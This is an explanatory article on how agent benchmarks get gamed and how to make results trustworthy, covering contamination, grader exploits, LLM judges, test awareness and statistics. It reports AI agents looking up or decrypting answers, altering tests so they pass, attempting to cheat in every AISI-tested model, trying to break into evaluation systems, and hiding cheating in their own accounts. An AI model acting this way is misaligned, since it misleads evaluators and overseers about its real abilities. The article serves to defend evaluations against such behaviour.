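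Four coding agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 85% of the points for novelty and about 80% for evidence that a reader can trace. They earned far fewer for the checks that make a finding believable: 11–16% for controls and rival explanations, 9–14% for robustness, and almost none for confirming a claim on independent data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that "genuine scientific discovery remains out of reach".

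The experiment can't support that conclusion, because all four agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode turned off. If the model matters more than the harness, the agents would be expected to score similarly, so their similar scores are not evidence of a limit that other models would also reach. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also far from the strongest model available. In HypoArena, with thinking turned on, it won 36% of its comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 71%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a mid-capability model and say they don't know whether frontier models would show the same gaps.

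The scores are also hard to interpret because each agent attempted each task only once, and nobody has yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. Some tasks contain only one block of data, which makes independent confirmation difficult or impossible. The novelty score may be too high, because the judge compares claims only with literature from before the original study. The studies date from 2018 to 2024, so a model that remembers one from training could repeat its finding and get credit for a new idea.

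The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more convincing than the conclusion, because it was nearly the same in all four harnesses and the gaps between strengths and weaknesses are large. Anyone who uses this model for data analysis should ask explicitly for controls and robustness checks. An evaluator could test whether the weakness is general by running several leading models on the same tasks with thinking turned on. Scoring the 40 original papers by the same criteria would provide a human baseline, which would be useful because published studies may also lose marks for controls and independent confirmation.

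## Keeping a benchmark from being gamed

In *TruthInsightBench*, a model can get credit for a new idea when it is only remembering a published study. The score is then as misleading as if someone had cheated. An agent can also score well without the ability being tested because it found the answers online, exploited the grader or faced a lenient judge. The score may also be the best of many attempts, or come from a model that behaves differently when it notices it is being tested.

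### Leaked answers

Contamination can happen in training or during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls contamination during the test "solution contamination" and points out that it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. In logs that CAISI reviewed in late 2025, GPT-5 passed hacking challenges three times, and o3 once, by finding published solutions online.

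Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured how much web access can raise a score. They collected mathematical research problems first solved in 2026 and gave seven agents 40 of them to solve again. Each agent had three hours per problem, and a proof counted only if two independent programs accepted it. One condition allowed no searching, another allowed searches of material published before any of the solutions, and the third allowed the live web. The table shows how many of the 40 problems each agent solved:

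| Agent | No search | Older material only | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In these runs, the harness sent agents back to work if they stopped early. Across these runs and a second set in which agents could stop when they liked, agents solved problems 181 times with the live web, and in 167 of those cases they had first opened a page with the solution. The live-web column therefore mostly measures the ability to find solutions online. The other columns may also overstate the agents' ability, because three problems with short solutions account for 44 of the 53 successes without the live web.

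A common defence is to use only material that appeared after the model's training data ends. This doesn't help if the agent can search the web, and it has become less reliable now that AI systems produce many of the solutions. For 55 of the 110 solved problems in the full *OpenFrontiers* collection, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A newer model from the same company may have inherited that work. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a score for each model that excludes problems solved by the model's own family or before its cutoff date. This leaves only 15 of the 40 problems for GPT-6.1 Sol, which solved 4 of them without searching.

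A private test set prevents both kinds of leak as long as it stays private. But every run on a commercial model sends the questions to the company that operates it, so the set becomes less private with each use. Keeping tasks private also doesn't fix a bad grader. The version of CVE-Bench that CAISI uses, which tests whether models can exploit known security flaws, includes private tasks, and models still found ways to fool its scoring.

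For tests with a constructed world, generating new cases from fresh seeds is probably the best defence. If the provider's lowest price or the broken promise in the mailbox is new in every test, an agent can't reuse an old answer. It can still learn how the generator works, as GPT-5 did with TERMS-Bench. For example, if the broken promise is always three weeks old, agents will learn to look for it in messages from that time. The evaluator should therefore keep some types of case out of the public version.

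Limiting web access is simple when the task doesn't need it. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in security tests install software and visit only approved sites. An assistant that needs to compare internet prices could search a frozen copy of the relevant pages.

BrowseComp tests how well agents find information on the web, so it can't run offline. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test, found an encrypted copy of its answers online and decrypted all 1,266. In one set-up, Anthropic found that the model had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model again got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%, so rerunning the questions gave a fairer estimate of the model's ability.

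### Agents that exploit the grader

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks for their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Seven had tasks that didn't properly test the ability they were meant to measure, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task because it could change the tests used to grade it.

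Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this kind of inspection. Their system, BenchJack, is a coding agent that reads a benchmark's code and tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. It reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine. The most damaging flaws usually arose because the agent and the grader shared an environment or because the grader relied on results that the agent could alter.

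BenchJack shows what a determined attacker could do, which is different from what agents do in ordinary tests. In CAISI's logs from 2025, agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded, and successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks. For example, o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem on 5 of 498 programming tasks, and none of the other four models did this.

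Results from 2026 are more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

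The most important repair is to isolate grading from the agent. The grader should run outside the agent's environment, on a copy of the agent's work, and the agent should not be able to read the answers or change the scoring files. Isolation is hard to add later. When Wang and colleagues patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four already had sound designs, and three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% in all of them. It reached zero in two, although another attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

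Isolation also protects the evaluator's other systems. In one AISI test that was accidentally impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

Grading the final state instead of signs of effort also prevents some exploits. CVE-Bench once gave credit for an attack if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by about 33 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every correct final state and checking that nothing unrelated has changed. For the internet contract, the grader should also check that the agent hasn't cancelled any other service.

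An agent can reach the required end state by a method the task didn't intend. In one CVE-Bench task, it had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding, but GPT-4o flooded the server with data instead. Someone has to read the transcripts to catch this. CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious runs for people to check. The models did better when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases that reviewers miss. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work.

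An agent's own account is not enough to establish whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, therefore counts an attempt to cheat only when the agent's commands show what it was trying to do. Language models read every run, people check each finding, and the published audit lists the attempts with their scores.

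The rules have to be clear before anyone can judge whether an agent broke them. CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although it considered reading the software's source code legitimate. Its new instructions allow agents to read the source code and ban only outside analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks. The instructions for an office test should likewise specify whether the assistant may contact other providers or bluff about their prices.

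Companies that report scores can also make these repairs. The developer Poolside found leaks in all four agent benchmarks it used for the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It removed leaked solutions from the task files, sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and reviewed its own runs for cheating.

### Judges that accept wrong answers

An LLM judge can give credit for a bad answer even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, accepted an empty reply to tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

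Before using a judge, the evaluator should give it answers whose correct grades are already known. If the hidden problem is the manager's broken promise, the trial answers could include:

- an empty report;
- a vague one, such as "some client matters may be outstanding";
- one that names the wrong client;
- one that lists every message in the mailbox;
- one that tells the judge to award full marks;
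- a correct report in unusual words, to make sure the judge isn't too strict.

The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts also shows how much it hides differences between systems. If it accepts all correct answers and a share *a* of the wrong ones, then

reported difference = true difference × (1 − *a*)

At the 63% acceptance rate from the LoCoMo audit, a true ten-point lead would look like less than four points.

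To keep an agent's text from influencing the judge, Wang and colleagues recommend marking where the text begins and ends, removing anything that looks like an instruction, and checking the judge's verdicts against fixed rules where possible. Removing instructions could damage a test of office work, because a good email to a colleague may contain them. Marking the text and testing the judge with hostile examples would be safer there.

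### Publishing only the best attempt

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice on a public leaderboard.

Suppose a company tests ten versions of an assistant on 120 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of passing each task. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the ten will average about 57%. Anyone who sees only that score will think the company has made progress.

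The bias is smaller in a large test. Anthropic disclosed that it reported the highest of several single-agent BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6, but the test had 1,266 questions, so luck alone probably added little. In a small test, the company should run the chosen version again on new cases and publish that score, which would average 50% in the example. A leaderboard can also require companies to register every attempt in advance and show the number of attempts next to the published score.

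### Models that recognise a test

An assistant that suspects the internet provider is simulated might lie more freely because nobody would be harmed, or behave better because someone may be watching. One that suspects it is in a memory test might save facts that it wouldn't save in real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts and asked questions such as whether the user had a real need. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's other models. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so current ones may do better. However, a model that recognises a test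 when asked might not notice it otherwise.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which altering models' internal awareness of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that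 the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Evaluators can use the *EvalDetectBench* software to measure how recognisable their tests are. The real transcripts they compare against should come from the same model family as the test transcripts, because Li and colleagues found that all the models they checked rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use. To check whether recognition affects a particular result, an evaluator could run the same cases with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names. If the agent lies to the provider much more often when the signs are present, its ordinary test score poorly predicts its behaviour at work.

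### Secrecy and openness

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game but also harder to check. Penfield Labs could find the errors in LoCoMo only because the conversations and answers were public. CAISI gives a similar example from SWE-bench, a programming test in which some agents could see later versions of the code. Because the leaderboard's transcripts were public, outsiders could work out how much this had affected the scores.

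Secrecy can also limit what an evaluator may say about a model. METR had a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

CAISI suggests several compromises. A benchmark's developers can release the solutions only on request, which makes them harder for automated programs to collect. Evaluators can publish transcripts for a representative part of the test and keep the rest private. If they can't share any transcripts, they can still describe the settings and how they checked for cheating.

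For a simulated office, the developers could publish the software that generates the mailboxes, along with some sample cases, and keep the seeds for the real test private. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the private cases, as Mao did for the frozen research questions. If the public and private cases come from the same generator, comparing scores on them helps to detect leaks. A model that gets 80% on many public cases and 60% on equally many private ones has probably learned something specific to the public cases.

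### Trial runs with agents that should fail

Before releasing a test, its developers should run agents that lack the ability it measures. These are some useful ones:

| Agent | Kind of test | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sends empty replies | All | The grader gives credit for doing nothing |
| Has another user's notes | Memory | The agent can guess the facts or find them in the later session |
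| Repeats the same offer every round | Negotiation | The counterpart gives in by itself |
| Reports every message as a problem | Problem discovery | False alarms cost too little |
| Asks the same broad question about any data | Research questions | The judge rewards vague questions |
| Tries to raise its score without doing the task | All | The agent can exploit the grader |

Wang and colleagues' checklist counts a task as flawed if an empty reply can pass it. That rule is too strict for tests of memory, negotiation and problem discovery, because an assistant should sometimes report nothing or refuse a deal. But an agent that does nothing can score high when a benchmark has many such tasks. One scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks this way.

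One solution is to pair the cases. The evaluator generates the same mailbox with and without the broken promise, and the agent gets a point only if it reports the promise in the first and reports nothing in the second. An agent that always reports a problem or never reports one scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. The same method works for negotiation, with one provider whose lowest price is just below the office's ceiling and another whose lowest price is just above it.

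If an agent that should fail still gets points, the developers should read its successful runs and fix the tasks it passed. If it still gets some points after that, they should publish its score so that readers know how many points an agent can get without the ability being tested.

Developers also need to run a program that knows the answers, which Zhu and colleagues recommend as proof that the tasks are possible. If the program fails, the test is probably broken and will make good agents look bad. Tests can also break after release. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points. Developers should therefore repeat these runs whenever the environment or the grader changes.

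## Making results repeatable and differences real

Even a fair test that nobody has gamed can give different scores on different runs. If the office's assistant finds 80% of the planted problems on Monday and 74% on Thursday, it may have got worse, or something else in the test may have changed. Evaluators should hold as much of the test constant as they can and measure the effect of whatever still varies.

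| Source of variation | How to fix it | How to measure what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the model | Use the same settings in every run | Repeat each case several times |
| Changes to a hosted model | Request a dated version and test all agents within a few days | Rerun a few fixed cases at the start and end |
| Simulated users and counterparts | Keep the model, prompt and seeds the same, or use a program | Repeat some cases with a second simulator |
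| LLM judge | Keep the model version and instructions the same | Grade the same outputs twice and compare them with people's grades |
| Harness | Run every agent in one released version | Count crashed and ungraded runs, and regrade saved runs after any change |

### Why temperature zero does not repeat a run

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

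Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

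The cause is that computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides between them, and all the later text builds on that choice. Setting a seed for the model doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random sampling.

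Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Customers of a hosted model can't make this change themselves.

Small differences matter more for agents because each step depends on the one before. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the range. It also made DeepSWE-preview much worse, cutting the share of tasks it solved in the same harness from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4%. It is usually better to test an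 agent repeatedly at its normal settings than to set the temperature to zero.

### Hosted models that change

A company can change a hosted model without changing the model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough information for outsiders to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the company's safety evaluations.

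Outsiders can detect many changes to hosted models cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter return the probabilities it needs. For services that don't return them, an evaluator can rerun a small set of fixed cases.

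### Simulated users and judges

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks with seven models playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer model. Each customer model ran only once per task, so part of this range is due to chance, but the gap is large enough to reverse many comparisons between agents. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. Most often it gave information before the agent asked for it, which makes those runs a poor test of whether the agent asks the right questions.

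Using the same simulator for every agent makes the comparison fairer, but not necessarily realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information and objected less when something went wrong. Having a program choose the counterpart's moves, as TERMS-Bench does, removes most of the variation in the counterpart's behavior, but may make it even less like a person.

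Judges can vary too, even when the total score looks stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice with identical settings, at temperature zero. The total moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed. Choosing the better of two answers is probably harder than checking one against an answer key. On memory tests, *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports agreement among four judges, measured by kappa, of 0.89 for LongMemEval-S and 0.68 for LoCoMo. Judges also need checking against people. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), at least two people labelled each of 300 answers, and the judge matched their final labels 92.67% of the time.

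### When outsiders recalculate published scores

The harness can cause larger errors, which are hard to notice because a wrong score looks like any other. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) using its published records, without running any agent. On airline tasks, HAL's general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below an agent designed for that benchmark.

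The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so only 51% of its runs were graded, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every run, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, where a run can pass even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard.

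A new version of a grader can also change a ranking. Liu used a corrected grader to regrade saved runs from τ²-bench, another customer-service test, and one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Old and new scores are therefore comparable only if the same version graded both.

The rule for counting failed runs also matters. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) checked 50 popular software projects for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. Regrading the same saved outputs under different rules changed scores by up to 20.9 points.

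### How precise is a score?

Even with everything else fixed, a score depends on which cases the test happens to include. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new cases and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. For a share *p* of *n* independent cases, the Wilson interval is

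(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*), with z = 1.96

LoCoMo's commonly used categories range from 96 to 841 questions. For an agent that scores 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87% in the smallest category (77 of 96 right) and 77% to 83% in the largest (673 of 841 right). A five-point lead in the smallest category could therefore easily be due to chance.

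Repeating the same cases helps less than adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, but its success rate varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The between-task variance is then 0.09 and the average run-to-run variance is 0.07. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

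| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 1.8 points |

Repeating the same 100 tasks cannot bring the error below 3.0 points, because repeat runs give no information about other tasks. An evaluator who cares only about those 100 tasks can ignore the between-task variance, and five runs of each task would then give an error of 1.2 points.

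### Comparing agents on the same cases

The most efficient way to compare two agents is to give them the same cases, with the same seeds, and analyse the differences case by case. Otherwise, one agent may get easier mailboxes by luck. With shared cases, a mailbox so hard that both agents fail on it adds nothing to the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues share seeds across models in TERMS-Bench, which allows the same comparison for negotiators.

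Suppose two assistants each search the same 200 simulated mailboxes for a broken promise:

| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 140 | 20 |
| A misses it | 8 | 32 |

Assistant A succeeds in 160 of 200 cases (80%) and B in 148 (74%), a difference of six points. Treating these as two separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 14 points, so B could be better. But the assistants have the same outcome in 172 cases and differ in only 28. The evaluator can use this pairing by subtracting B's result from A's in each case, which gives 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The interval calculated from these values is about 1 to 11 points, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. With several runs per case, the evaluator should average each assistant's results for the case before subtracting.

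The same calculation shows how many cases a test needs. If the assistants disagree in 14% of cases, as here, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference takes about 300 cases when the difference is six points and about 1,200 when it is three.

### Questions from one conversation

These intervals assume that every case is independent. Twenty questions about one conversation aren't, because if the memory system stored that conversation badly, the agent may get many of them wrong for the same reason. A common approximation is

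effective number of questions = questions / (1 + (questions per conversation − 1) × correlation)

Suppose an agent gets 80% of 200 questions right, with 20 questions about each of ten conversations. If results on questions about the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 questions provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval widens from 74–85% to about 66–89%.

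Moves within a game are not independent. A player who overpays in an early auction has less money for every later one, so 30 weak bids may follow from a single mistake. The evaluator should therefore count each game, not each move, as one independent observation.

A bootstrap can calculate an interval without an estimate of the correlation. The evaluator draws whole conversations or games at random from the results, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. The evaluator calculates the score for 10,000 such samples and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. In their memory test, Mishra and Mishra draw whole stories this way and compare memory systems on identical tasks. They also published their hypotheses before the experiments and corrected for chance findings among their many comparisons. With only ten conversations, even a bootstrap interval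 is often too narrow.

### Average success and reliability

An average score doesn't show whether an agent will succeed every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will succeed in all of four independent tries at a task only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it will succeed in all four tries on 80% of the tasks. The second agent is easier to manage because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

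An evaluator can distinguish these agents only by running them repeatedly. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the evaluator estimates pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *m*. For eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 4, this is 70/210, or 33%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks.

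Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, a programming model, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average try. It solved 76.2% at least once in five tries and 49.1% all five times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 10% all five times, so the model solves many tasks nearly every time. GPT-4o was less steady on τ-bench's retail tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that it solved 61% of them on one try and 25% on all eight tries. Scores on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

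Pass@k is useful when a program can check each attempt and discard the failures, as with code. The office can't discard a contract its assistant has signed, so pass^k is the better measure there.

Newer models are more accurate, but they may not be much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is partly due to the measure, which scores consistency on each task as (2 × success rate − 1)². An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score, while one that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36. Reports should therefore give consistency alongside average success, not instead of it.

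A single recorded success is also weak evidence of ability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined results from five agents on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four of the paper's conditions: the grader gave the same result again, the agent had worked out the answer, its final report was true, and five repeat runs got the same grade. The other 65 were not necessarily false. A pass failed the first condition if nobody could rerun its grader, and an agent that passes a task 90% of the time would fail the repeat-run condition about two times in five.

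### Cost, tokens and time

Results should list cost next to the score because a better agent may not be worth its price. Suppose agent A costs 50 cents per mailbox and agent B costs 10 cents, and A finds six more broken promises in every 100 mailboxes. A then costs $40 more per 100 mailboxes, or about $6.70 for each extra broken promise it finds. The office should choose A if overlooking a broken promise costs it more than that.

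Published papers rarely provide the numbers for this calculation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found no cost figures in any of the twelve. Published costs can also be wrong. HAL's software counted some model calls twice, and Liu found doubled costs in 44 of the 94 leaderboard entries that could be checked. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some entries, it changed which agents looked like good value.

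Researchers should report token counts as well as monetary cost, because prices change. They should also state how they count text that the provider has stored from an earlier call. Totals should include failed attempts and calls made by the memory system. Running time should be reported separately, since a cheap agent may still be too slow for a live negotiation. Running time also depends on the hardware and how busy the service is.

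### What to report

Complete run records are often more useful than the score, because other people can regrade them or use them to answer new questions. When Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published records of a tool-safety test, they found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. The records should also show who took each action. In HAL's airline files, Liu found the grader's actions listed as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records.

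A report on a test of memory, negotiation or problem discovery should include the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | The dated version of every model, including the counterpart and judge; the harness and grader versions; the dates of the runs |
| Prompts | The full instructions for the agent, simulated users and judge |
| Seeds | The seeds used, and whether every agent got the same cases |
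| Number of runs | Runs per case, and whether the score is an average, the best run or the share of cases passed every time |
| Exclusions | Every case left out, the number of crashed or ungraded runs, and how the score counts them |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each score and each difference, and whether the independent unit is a question, conversation or game |
| Judge checks | Agreement with people on a sample, and agreement between two gradings of the same outputs |
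| Cost | Tokens, money at dated prices, and time per case |
| Transcripts | Complete records and grading code, or a representative sample if the test is private |
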